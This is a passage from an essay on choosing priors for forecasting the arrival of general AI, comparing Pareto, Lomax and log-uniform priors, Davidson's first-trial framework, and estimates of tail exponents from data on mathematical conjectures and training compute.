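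Jaynes answers the complaint about data by saying that a prior describes a state of knowledge, not something an experiment could measure. General AI has only one difficulty, so there is no frequency for the prior to match. Ord similarly distinguishes the Lindy effect in observed lifespans, which we can test, from the Lindy effect in rational estimates, which an experiment can't really refute. He thinks it is more useful to ask which priors, models and evidence produce the second kind. On this view, if a collection of solved problems didn't follow a Pareto law, that wouldn't show that a forecaster who had never seen it was unreasonable to use a Pareto prior. But a forecaster who had seen it and thought general AI was a similar kind of problem would have to take it into account.

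This reply works well against a demand for frequencies, but it doesn't help someone decide which quantity to be ignorant about. Robert and colleagues observe that Jeffreys's rule is consistent for powers of a quantity but not for other transformations that keep it positive. That matters for general AI because years and computation are different quantities. If the total computation spent on AI grows tenfold every five years, a 1/x prior on computation gives every five-year period the same weight, while a 1/x prior on years since 1956 gives 1961 to 1966 as much weight as 2026 to 2096. Two forecasters can therefore both say they know nothing about the scale of the problem and still disagree, and changing units won't resolve the disagreement.

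## Setting the minimum-effort cutoff

A power law can't hold down to zero effort. The formula (m/x)^α grows without limit as x shrinks, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the forecaster has to decide where the curve begins. That requires an opinion about the scale of the problem, which a forecaster using a scale-free prior doesn't have. The kind of cutoff determines whether that opinion still affects the forecast decades later.

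### A sharp cutoff

The ordinary Pareto distribution has a sharp cutoff, because it makes success impossible below the minimum m. Suppose people have already spent an effort z, larger than m, and failed. Dividing the survival function at x by its value at z gives

P(D > x, given D > z) = (m/x)^α / (m/z)^α = (z/x)^α

and m drops out. Take two forecasters in 1956 who count effort in years and use α = 1. One sets m at 1 year and the other at 50. The first gives general AI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 1976, and the second gives it none. If both are still waiting at the end of 2026, they agree completely, and each gives it a 12.5% chance within the next ten years.

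This is convenient for anyone who distrusts their own guess at m. In a Pareto forecast, Davidson reads m as the time people have already spent trying. But the second forecaster was far more sceptical than the first, and by 2026 that scepticism has no effect. The sharp cutoff also creates a strange jump at m. The second forecaster's chance of success is zero for fifty years, then rises in 2007 to about 2% a year, the highest it will ever be, though nobody in 1956 had a reason to expect such a jump that year.

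### A soft cutoff

The Lomax distribution, with survival function (c/(c+x))^α, allows success from the start but makes it unlikely while effort is small compared with c. After a failed effort z, the forecast becomes

P(D > x, given D > z) = ((c+z)/(c+x))^α

Here the formula still depends on c. With α = 1, the chance of success within t further units of effort is t/(c + z + t), and the median further effort needed is c + z.

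Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives an example of what goes wrong without c. Someone sees that a new building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month, even though buildings usually last for decades. Setting c at 50 years gives a much more sensible median remaining lifetime of 50 years and one month. If the building were still there after 500 years, the median would be another 550 years, and the choice of c would hardly matter.

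The choice of c will affect forecasts for general AI for a long time. Short-range forecasts will differ by more than 10% from those made without a cutoff until failed effort reaches nine times c. If c is 299 years, that would happen around the year 4650.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson reaches the same soft cutoff by changing Laplace's rule. He treats each year of research as a trial and lets the forecaster choose p, the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(1/p + n). If p is 1/300, the chance is 1/300 in the first year, 1/301 in the second if the first fails, and so on. The chance that the first n years all fail is then

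299/300 × 300/301 × … × (298 + n)/(299 + n) = 299/(299 + n)

since everything else cancels. In general,

c = 1/p − 1

P(no success in n years) = c/(c + n)

This is the Lomax survival function with α = 1. Choosing p = 1/300 therefore gives general AI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start. This approach also avoids the trial-size problem in Laplace's rule, as long as p changes with trial length. For example, monthly trials with p = 1/3,589 give the same c of 299 years.

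Davidson counts 64 failed years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 and asks for the chance of general AI by the end of 2036. That chance is 16/(c + 80). As an illustration, the last column below shows the chance for the ten years after 2026 if that year ends without general AI. There would then be 70 failed years, and the chance would be 10/(c + 80).

| First-trial probability p | Cutoff c, in years | AGI by 2036, given failure to 2020 | Illustration: AGI by 2036, given failure to 2026 |
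|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Six more years without success reduce every forecast by the same three eighths, because the deadline is fixed and six of the sixteen years before it have passed.

The table also helps to show where very low forecasts come from. With p = 1/1000, the chance of success in the first sixteen years after 1956 was 1.6%, and 64 years of failure lowered the chance for the next sixteen years only to 1.5%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failure lowers the chance from 94% to 20%. As Davidson points out, a very low forecast for 2036 within his framework has to come mainly from a belief, held before the work began, that general AI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Someone who bases such a forecast on the long record of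 failed attempts is therefore giving the wrong reason.

### Four reference classes

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that the framework depends very heavily on the choice of p. Davidson estimates p from reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble general AI in some respect.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Biologists in 1927 didn't know that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. There were no working airplanes in 1900, and people landed on the Moon in 1969. Davidson lists 11 such successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes is a biased sample, his conservative estimate gives general AI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which implies p = 1/300.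 An optimistic estimate of 50% in the first fifty years gives about 1/50. He also wants at least a 5% chance in the first fifty years, which requires p to be roughly 1/1000 or more.

Another class consists of technologies that transformed work and society, for which Davidson counts two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in ten thousand years would suggest a tiny annual chance, but he assumes such events are more likely when technology is improving faster. That gives a chance between 1/40 and 1/130 for 1957, depending on how one measures technological progress. General AI is only one thing that could transform society, so its chance should be lower, and he prefers a p of no more than 1/100. With only two cases, the estimate depends heavily on what one counts as a transformation.

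He also checks whether the method would predict too many successes if applied to other technologies. By his count, scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade, and uses this to cap p at 1/100, though he doesn't trust the exact figure.

The best data come from the class he considers least relevant, notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. AI-assisted proofs have probably raised this rate since, but they shouldn't raise p, because the prior has to exclude achievements of AI research.

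Davidson favours a p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. He doesn't use a formula to combine the classes.

Some of this evidence, such as the Moon landing, wasn't available in 1956. That isn't much of a problem, because the isolated person whom Davidson imagines is allowed to know how other fields fared. But they mustn't let AI's own failure influence p, because the update on failed years already accounts for it.

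### How much judgement is too much?

Davidson accepts the obvious criticism that all this is subjective. He calls each of his arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. The ambitions would presumably give a much lower p, since people pursued most of them for centuries without success.

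He replies that using a few reference classes as well as we can is better than using none, and that several weak arguments together can still narrow the range. I think the first point is right, because Laplace's rule also requires a judgement about p, which it sets at one half without using any cases. The second point is less convincing, because two of the four classes give only upper limits on p. The lower end of the range therefore depends almost entirely on how similar general AI is to the successes in the first class.

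One of the three academics who reviewed the report thought its central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single figure, but wouldn't bet money on it, and expected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors the report had missed. The reviewer objected mainly to using a single probability distribution, because it can't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from a coin we know nothing about. A set of distributions, each with its own degree of confidence, would keep that difference. Davidson accepted that it probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and described the report as one perspective among several.

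A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because general AI has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. This is a fair complaint about the name, since no one in 1957 was making a self-contained attempt at general AI that could have succeeded or failed. But a forecaster can calculate c without imagining such an attempt, by asking how long the work would need for an even chance of success, or how likely it was to succeed within a century. These questions are hard but meaningful, and Davidson mostly takes this approach himself.

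### Is Laplace's rule really too high?

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule mainly because it gives a 50% chance of general AI in the first year. A reader who commented on the report objected that 50% may not have been absurd at the time, since the people who planned the Dartmouth workshop were very optimistic. The reader also noted that the high first-year probability matters less as time passes. If we rule out general AI until 2028, Laplace's rule gives about 10% by 2036, close to the report's overall central estimate of 8%.

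Davidson replied that 50% would have been too high whatever the participants believed. Even his best examples of fast progress took more than fifty years on average, and they exclude projects that failed. He accepted the participants' optimism as some reason for a higher p, but it seems a weak reason to me because the workshop proposal promised a significant advance on one or more problems over a summer, which is far less than general AI.

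He also pointed out that the reader had compared estimates based on different assumptions. His 8% estimate assumed only that general AI would not be built by the end of 2020. Assuming that it would not be built by the end of 2028 lowers the estimate to about 4%. That estimate also accounts for the rapid growth in researchers and computation, which Laplace's rule, applied year by year, leaves out. Counting only calendar years, with p = 1/300, would give 2.1%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

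The track record also counts against Laplace's rule. In 1956 the rule gave only a 1.5% chance of failure in all of the next 64 years, while p = 1/300 gave 82%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two would have had less than 2% left on Laplace's rule by the end of 2020. The track record does little to narrow the range that Davidson favours. The chance of failure until 2020 was 61% under p = 1/100 and 94% under p = 1/1000, so the record favours the lower value by only about 1.5 to 1. The choice within that range still depends on the reference classes.

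The reader's best point was that we may call general AI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work hadn't produced it. If so, lowering p for that reason and then updating on the failed years counts the same evidence twice. Davidson thought the description would have been apt even in 1956, since general AI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range, which would then be too conservative. It seems hard for anyone to rule out this influence on their own estimate.

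### When did the work begin?

A forecaster also has to decide which years count as failures. Davidson defines the start date as a time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The natural choice is 1956. He also considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy machines with about as much computing power as a human brain. If general AI could not be built without that much power, the failures of the 1960s are no evidence that it is difficult now.

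If the count starts in 2000, there are only 20 failed years by the end of 2020, and the chance of general AI by 2036 becomes 16/(c + 36). Laplace's figure rises from 20% to 43%. The chance rises from 8.9% to 12% for p = 1/100 and from 4.2% to 4.8% for p = 1/300, but barely changes for p = 1/1000. In the illustration for the ten years after 2026, starting in 2000 gives 7.4% instead of 5.6% for p = 1/100, and 3.0% instead of 2.6% for p = 1/300.

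The start date makes little difference when p is low because the forecast depends only on the sum of c and the number of failed years. Dropping 44 years of failure therefore has the same effect as subtracting 44 from c. With p = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 is equivalent to keeping 1956 and raising p to 1/256. This change is much smaller than the factor of three by which reasonable people might disagree about p.

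The start date could also be much earlier. People have tried to automate parts of their work since antiquity, and with a start in 5000 BC, even Laplace's rule gives only about a 0.2% chance of general AI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is misleading, because technology progressed far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When he weights years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years. Including them lowers the forecast for p = 1/300 from 4.2% to about 3%.

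A later start date can also partly correct a flaw in the soft cutoff. Under the Lomax distribution, the chance of success per year is highest in the first year, although general AI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Someone who thinks the first ten years were hopeless could start counting in 1966, but the chance would still jump from zero to its maximum, as it does with a sharp cutoff.

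Davidson gets a smoother rise by supposing that general AI needs several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. With two achievements and p = 1/100 for each, the chance that both succeed within a century is 25%, the same as for a single achievement with p = 1/300, but the chance that both succeed in the first year is only 1 in 10,000. The annual chance then climbs, overtakes that of the single-achievement model after about 33 years, and peaks after about 70. Given failure until 2020, the probability of general AI by 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements, compared with 4.2% with one. With a hundred achievements and the same 25% chance for the first century, it is 6.9%. These figures assume only that at least one achievement is still missing. A forecaster who knew that several were missing would have to give a lower probability.

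## Choosing the tail exponent of a Pareto prior

With a sharp cutoff, the minimum m stops affecting a Pareto forecast once work has passed it, but the tail exponent α continues to matter. After an amount of effort z has failed, the chance that one more small unit of effort succeeds is about α/z, so doubling α doubles that chance however long the work has gone on. Scale invariance doesn't determine α, so the forecaster has to get it from judgement, a further argument or data.

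### How much ignorance α expresses

Each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the prior probability that still more is needed by 10^(−α). With α = 1, this leaves a tenth of the probability, so 90% of the prior lies within a factor of ten of the minimum effort. With α = 0.1, it leaves 79%, so only 21% of the prior lies in that range. The last two columns of the table are for effort measured in calendar years, given 70 years of failure.

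| α | Prior within a factor of ten of m | Median difficulty | Success in the next 10 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1.4m | 23% | 29 years |
| 1 | 90% | 2m | 12.5% | 70 years |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4m | 6.5% | 210 years |
| 0.155 | 30% | 88m | 2.0% | about 6,100 years |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024m | 1.3% | about 72,000 years |

The fourth row is the boundary of Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, which allows no interval from X to 10X to hold more than 30% of the prior. For a Pareto distribution and any X of at least m,

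P(X < D < 10X) = (m/X)^α × (1 − 10^(−α))

This is largest at X = m, where the first factor is 1. The test therefore requires 1 − 10^(−α) ≤ 0.3, which gives

α ≤ −log₁₀(0.7) ≈ 0.155

The common choice of α = 1 puts 90% of the probability in one order of magnitude, three times the test's limit. Someone who chooses it because they have no idea of the scale is in effect claiming to be 90% sure of the order of magnitude. After updating on 70 years of failure, α = 1 still gives a 90% chance that general AI arrives between 70 and 700 years after 1956.

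A soft cutoff weakens the claim but doesn't remove it. Under a Lomax distribution with α = 1, the most probable tenfold range runs from c/√10 to c√10 and holds 52% of the probability. For Davidson's preferred c of 299 years, this range is 95 to 946 years. A Lomax prior passes the test only if α is below about 0.26. This is a problem for anyone who defends α = 1 by appealing to ignorance alone, but not for Davidson, who takes c from reference classes and so doesn't claim ignorance of the scale.

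### Arguments for α = 1

Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success amounts to choosing α = 1. According to a popular rule of thumb, something that has lasted T years will last about T more. Ord points out that α must then be 1 if T is the median further wait, but 2 if T is the mean, which is how the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot and Taleb read the rule.

A separate argument, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, gives α = 1. He starts from the scale-free prior 1/x for a thing's total lifespan x, then assumes that we are observing it at a random moment in its life. For any lifespan longer than its present age, the likelihood of observing it at that age is proportional to 1/x. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a density proportional to 1/x², which is a Pareto with α = 1. Gott tested the random-moment assumption on the 44 Broadway plays running when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had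 closed, all within his 95% intervals.

These successes are weak evidence about α. Ord shows that if the moment is random, "as long again" is too low half the time and too high half the time for any distribution of lifespans, including human ones, which have no heavy tail. The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful for general AI, because people ask about its arrival most often when progress looks fast, and those moments are hardly a random sample of the years since 1956.

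### An infinite average

The mean of a Pareto distribution is the area under its survival function:

E(D) = m + ∫ (m/x)^α dx, with x running from m to infinity

The mean of a Pareto prior with minimum difficulty m and tail exponent α is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. At α = 1, each order of magnitude of difficulty is ten times less probable than the one before, but the difficulties in it are ten times as large. Each therefore adds the same 2.3m to the mean, and the sum grows without limit. If α is below 1, each order of magnitude adds more than the one before.

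Under a Pareto prior, D is certain to be finite even when its mean is infinite, so an infinite mean doesn't imply that the problem will never be solved. The medians in the table are finite too. Ord also rejects the complaint that an infinite mean makes the distribution unphysical, since a mean summarizes possibilities and nobody ever observes one. He takes more seriously the worry that the mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any yet seen, where some unforeseen cause could cut off the tail.

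Suppose 70 years of work have failed, α = 1, and people would give up after 10,000 years in total. On average, they would then work for another 347 years. If they would persist for a billion years instead, the average rises to 1,153. The median further wait and the chance of success in the next ten years are the same in both cases. A planner can therefore use the median or the near-term chance without making assumptions about the very distant future, but the mean requires them. Ord advises caution about extreme percentiles for the same reason.

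Setting a limit also makes the expected cost finite. If α = 1, a funder who has spent z and will stop at 10z has a 90% chance of success and should expect to spend a further 2.3z. If α = 0.155, the chance of success falls to 30% and the expected further spending rises to 7.1z.

### A 1/t tail from an uncertain growth rate

A heavy tail can also come from a model in which progress speeds up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Xiaoyu Li and three colleagues, October 2026) models AI that does AI research. Improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to capability raised to a power ε, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if ε is positive, but not otherwise.

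The wait has a 1/t tail because ε may be only just above zero. If g is the current growth rate and π(0) is the forecaster's probability density for ε at zero, then for large t,

P(wait > t, given ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g × P(ε > 0) × t)

which is a power law with α = 1. In the paper's worked example, where capability initially doubles about every four and a half months, the right-hand side is 8.67 months divided by t. At ten years this is already within 0.2 percentage points of the full calculation. The mean wait is infinite even though a positive ε makes the explosion certain. If the forecaster knew ε, the random timing of improvements would produce only an exponential tail, so all of the heaviness comes from not knowing it.

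The tail exponent α depends on the density of ε near zero, which is roughly flat here. If the density were proportional to ε near zero, α would be 2, and if it were proportional to 1/√ε, α would be 0.5. The same relation holds when averaging over an unknown hazard rate λ, where a prior proportional to λ^(α−1) near zero gives a tail exponent of α. In both models, a smaller α means the forecaster gives more probability to rates barely above zero.

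The result depends on the strong assumptions that AI does all of the research, that every improvement helps, that ε never changes, and that neither computation nor data limits progress. In a version with a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, capability never reaches infinity, so there is no date to forecast. The paper also concerns the waiting time in months from a point when AI already does the research, whereas D is the total effort needed to build general AI. One could consistently use α = 1 for the waiting time and a much smaller α for D. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, offer no forecast, and say that their calculation doesn't validate their prior for ε.

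### Estimating α from solved problems

Cotton-Barratt finds it hard to see how anyone could derive α from first principles. He suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. Solved problems alone would give too high an estimate, because the hardest problems are still open, but a standard method can include the open problems too.

Let x be the effort at which someone solved a problem, or the effort so far if it is open. A solved problem contributes its density, αm^α/x^(α+1), to the likelihood. An open one contributes the chance of surviving this long, (m/x)^α. With k solved problems, the logarithm of the whole likelihood is

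k ln α − α × (sum of ln(x/m) over all problems) + a constant

and it is largest when

α = k / (sum of ln(x/m) over all problems)

Open problems add to the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the estimate of α. If the problems are independent, the estimate's relative error is about 1/√k.

Difficulty is best documented for mathematical conjectures, where it is measured in years. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures proved since 1960, with the year each was posed. With m = 1 year, the formula gives α = 0.29. With m = 10, which leaves 55 conjectures, it gives 0.74, and with m = 30, which leaves 35, it gives 1.33. If the data followed a power law, α would be about the same for each m.

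The fit is poor in other ways. A Pareto with m = 1 and α = 0.29 predicts that mathematicians would prove about 30 of the 61 within ten years, but they proved seven. Another 47, or 77% of the list, took more than ten years and up to a hundred, which is a single order of magnitude. Someone who thought that general AI belonged in this class would have a good idea of the scale of the problem and no reason to use a scale-free prior. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies show the same sensitivity to m. Matching their median of 75 years requires an α of 0.16 if m is one year and 0.34 if it is ten.

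Kang and colleagues leave out conjectures that are still open or turned out to be false. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 60 resolved conjectures and 84 open ones. If the open ones were on average as old, on a logarithmic scale, as the resolved ones were when they were resolved, including the open ones would multiply α by 60/144. This would reduce the 0.29 above to 0.12, which would pass Cotton-Barratt's test. Because the calculation mixes two lists, it is only a rough guide to the size of the correction.

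### Is it a power law at all?

Two studies that include open conjectures support a constant chance of solution per year. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) calculates the share of conjectures still open at each age that were solved at that age, without assuming how this share changes with age. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fits her results closely. Hisano and Sornette settle on a chance of 1% a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years.

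To match a hazard rate at a given level of effort, a Pareto needs an α equal to the effort times that rate. For Bergal's exponential, that α is 0.06 after ten years and 0.6 after a hundred, which explains why estimates of α rise with m. If general AI followed an exponential with a known rate, 70 years of failure would be no reason to expect a longer wait.

Hisano and Sornette chose the exponential because it was simpler, but they couldn't rule out a power law. One of the other curves they tried has a power-law tail with α = 0.5, and it did not fit significantly worse than the exponential. The two curves differ widely where there are no data, with 9% of conjectures lasting more than a thousand years under the power law and 0.005% under the exponential.

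Growth in the number of mathematicians could also make a power law look exponential. If total effort grows by a steady 2% a year, roughly the world population growth rate that Hisano and Sornette use as a proxy, a Pareto distribution in effort eventually becomes an exponential distribution in years with a rate of 0.02α. A rate of 1% a year then implies α = 0.5, and Bergal's rate implies 0.3. But Kang and colleagues found no significant change since 1960 in how long proofs took, though growing effort should have shortened that time. Their evidence is weak, because conjectures proved later could have been open for longer.

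Selection distorts all of these figures. Hisano and Sornette think their list misses many conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades, since a conjecture usually has to resist attempts to solve it to become famous. That would make α too low when m is small. Bergal adds that people may remember an old conjecture more readily if somebody solved it, which would make α too high. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

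One remedy is to use a list drawn up in advance, such as the 24 questions about three-dimensional spaces and related groups that the mathematician William Thurston published in 1982. Three were requests for software, and mathematicians have settled 19 of the other 21. The formula gives α = 0.28 with m = 1 and 0.94 with m = 10, so hindsight can't be the only reason the estimate depends on m. However, 12 of the 19 answers came between 2009 and 2013, often because one result settled several questions, so the list contains far fewer than 19 independent data points.

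### What AI did to the data in 2026

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, and AI has made them cruder. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points. The formula would assign it 80 years, but that figure mostly reflects when a capable model became available. At the other extreme, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge in which AI models solved over half of ten research-level questions within a week.

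Counting effort directly doesn't solve the problem, because a person's hours and a model's computation have no obvious common unit. For example, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers says GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

A burst of solutions also raises the estimate of α, because it adds to the number solved while the ages of the problems barely change. If AI had solved a quarter of Hisano and Sornette's 84 open conjectures in one year, the estimate would have risen by 35%, even though the conjectures would have been no easier. The recent successes are also a selected sample. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances on August 1, and by October the company had released about 720 manuscripts.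 Estimating α would require counting every problem that the models tried and failed to solve as well.

The simplest solution is to cut off the data before AI became good at mathematics, for example at the end of 2019, and to count problems solved later as open. The formula needs no change. The cutoff also satisfies Davidson's rule that the prior must exclude the achievements of AI research. Hisano and Sornette's data end in January 2012 and Bergal's in 2020, so both already largely meet this condition.

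Even so, the estimates above run from 0.12 to 1.33, and most of that spread comes from the choice of m and the treatment of open problems. Cotton-Barratt suspects people will find the width of a log-uniform prior easier to judge, because they only have to say how easy and how hard the problem could plausibly be.

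## Choosing the range of a log-uniform prior

In a log-uniform prior, the lower bound x is the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, and the upper bound y is the most it could plausibly take. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the share of Cotton-Barratt's flat box that z has covered on the logarithmic scale:

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 10 million, the prior spans six orders of magnitude. A thousand researcher-years cover two of them, which gives a 33% chance of success. To pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test of ignorance, the prior must span at least three and a third orders of magnitude.

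### Where the box fails

Cotton-Barratt calls his approximation "locally" log-uniform. A log-uniform prior needs endpoints to keep its total probability finite, though few people's real beliefs end so abruptly. He also describes two situations in which the prior fits poorly because the forecaster knows something definite about the work.

Part of the problem may be predictable and take a known amount of work. Suppose the project takes 1,000 units of routine work plus an unknown amount that is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000 units. Half of the probability for the total then lies between 1,001 and 2,000 units, which is less than a third of an order of magnitude. For totals far above 1,000, the routine part hardly matters and the distribution is nearly log-uniform.

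The prior should have a spike at the top of its range if people already know a slow, repetitive method that would work at an effort of 100,000 but don't know whether a quicker one exists. Suppose there is an even chance that no quicker method exists, and the other half of the probability is spread evenly across the five orders of magnitude below 100,000. If people have spent 10,000 without success, the probability that they will need the slow method is 5/6.

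### How the upper bound drives the forecast

Once an effort z has failed, the log-uniform prior's hazard rate is

h(z) = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

Of the two bounds, only y still affects the forecast. The Pareto's hazard rate, α/z, is the same at this point if

α = 1 / ln(y/z)

The table gives this α for three distances from the upper bound and shows how far the two forecasts diverge over the next tenfold increase in effort.

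| Orders of magnitude left | Matching α | Success from 10% more effort, log-uniform | Success in the next tenfold, log-uniform | Success in the next tenfold, Pareto | Total effort for an even chance, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 4.1% | 100% | 63% | 3.2z |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.7% | 17% | 15% | 1,000z |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10,000,000,000z |

The choice between a log-uniform and a Pareto prior hardly matters for forecasting the next tenfold increase when six or twenty orders of magnitude remain before the log-uniform prior's upper limit, y. It matters a great deal when only one remains, because the log-uniform prior guarantees success by y and the Pareto doesn't.

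An error in y also matters more when y is close. Raising y by a factor of ten lowers the chance of success in the next tenfold increase from 100% to 50% if one order of magnitude was left, from 17% to 14% if six were left, and from 5% to 4.8% if twenty were left.

The formula also helps judge a tail exponent. A Pareto prior with α = 1 has the same hazard rate as a log-uniform prior whose upper bound is only 2.7 times the effort already spent. After 70 years of failure, a forecaster who uses α = 1 therefore gives general AI the same chance of arriving in the coming year as someone who is certain it will arrive within 190 years of the Dartmouth workshop. Few people who say they know nothing about the difficulty would accept that upper bound.

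### Bounds for training computation

Davidson tries a log-uniform prior on the computation used to develop the largest AI systems, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. He takes both bounds from biology. His colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate is that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second. Davidson supposes that developers would have to run such a system for at least two weeks, or about a million seconds, to find its faults. Multiplying these figures gives a lower bound of 10^21 FLOP.

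The upper bound is the computation that nervous systems performed over all of evolution, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 FLOP. She assumes that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 of these animals were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, for about 10^16 seconds.

The bounds are twenty orders of magnitude apart. Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that general AI needs more computation than evolution used, which leaves 4% for each order. By his count, AI developers had already ruled out 2.7 orders by 2020. On his lower spending assumption, they would cover about 3.3 more by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is

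(3.3 × 4%) / (100% − 2.7 × 4%) = 15%

On his higher spending assumption it is 29%.

Davidson also uses the same two biological figures in his first-trial framework, with evolution's computation as the point where general AI becomes an even chance, which gives 13% and 22%. Each failure lowers the chance that the next step will succeed in that framework, but raises it in the log-uniform model. He thinks the log-uniform model is better for someone who is confident that evolution's computation would be enough, because the first-trial framework has no good way to represent an amount of effort by which success is very likely. His final estimate for computation gives the log-uniform model a quarter of the weight.

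### Is evolution an upper bound?

Yudkowsky argues that evolution's computation tells us nothing about general AI, because people who design AI will use computation so differently. He observes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy quotes and answers him in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

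Karnofsky replies that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so an amount that was enough for evolution should be enough for them. He accepts that that amount might be a bad median estimate, but still thinks it is relevant as a soft upper bound. He would also take an estimate based on watts seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and we had no better measure, but computation seems to him to be a better one.

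Karnofsky's reply is partly right, since an upper bound doesn't have to describe how anyone will actually build general AI. But the slow method does have to work. Cotra's figure covers only the computation inside nervous systems, and a rerun of evolution would also need a simulated world for the animals to live in. One commenter on the post objected that nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the figure and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

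The probability of each order of magnitude is not very sensitive to the estimate of the compute needed to simulate evolution. If a correction made that estimate a hundred billion billion times larger, it would add twenty orders of magnitude to the twenty that remain, and each would have a 2.5% chance instead of 5%. A forecaster who finds 5% too high therefore could not get close to zero by disputing the estimate, even with a correction this large.

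Yudkowsky has the same complaint about bounds based on neural networks. He suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT architecture would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, in which case its estimated training cost would not be an upper bound on the difficulty of building general AI. Models trained with related methods have since gone far beyond that level, which weakens his example, though developers have also changed the methods.

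### Should the probability be even?

Even if evolution does give an upper bound, spreading the probability evenly below it is a further assumption. Two commenters on Karnofsky's post debated this using a range from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP. One defended the even spread, arguing that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough and 10^23 would not, we should start by assuming a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. The other pointed out that this gives a 20% chance of success within the next four orders of magnitude, and thought the true figure for anything derived from brute-force evolution was much lower.

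The defender replied that the 20% covers every method that people might find, and that it is a reasonable estimate based on this consideration alone, though people should also weigh other considerations. The defender considered log-uniform guesses a good rule of thumb for unknown quantities in general, including the mass of a random object in the universe. In computer science, a slow algorithm often shows that a problem is solvable, and later improvements from 10^40 steps to 10^30 seemed routine to the defender, at least for problems of that size.

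The critic and the defender disagreed mainly about this last claim. The critic agreed that programmers often cut the compute a task needs by a factor of ten, but thought that cutting it by a factor of 10^10 almost always requires a different kind of algorithm, whose compute needs are unrelated to the old one's. On this view, we learn hardly more about a cleverer method from knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 FLOP than from knowing that it takes 10^70. The defender thought that the compute one algorithm needs is often a useful guide even to what a very different one needs. Neither offered a count of cases, which would be needed to settle the question.

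The critic's other main point was that neural networks improve less and less as they grow. If so, success is more likely early in the range than late. This is a good argument against spreading the probability evenly, but if anything it supports a figure above 20% for the first four orders of magnitude rather than below it.

The defender also conceded that a log-uniform prior doesn't suit extremely wide ranges. If the bounds were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), its median would be about 2^(2^99), which is extremely close to the upper bound on any scale suited to such numbers. The defender would guess something nearer 2^(2^50), which amounts to spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. The log-uniform prior is therefore a convention for moderately wide ranges, and twenty orders of magnitude seems moderate enough. Between 10^23 and 10^43, using the double logarithm would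 lower the median only from 10^33 to about 10^31.4 and raise the probability of the first four orders of magnitude from 20% to 26%.

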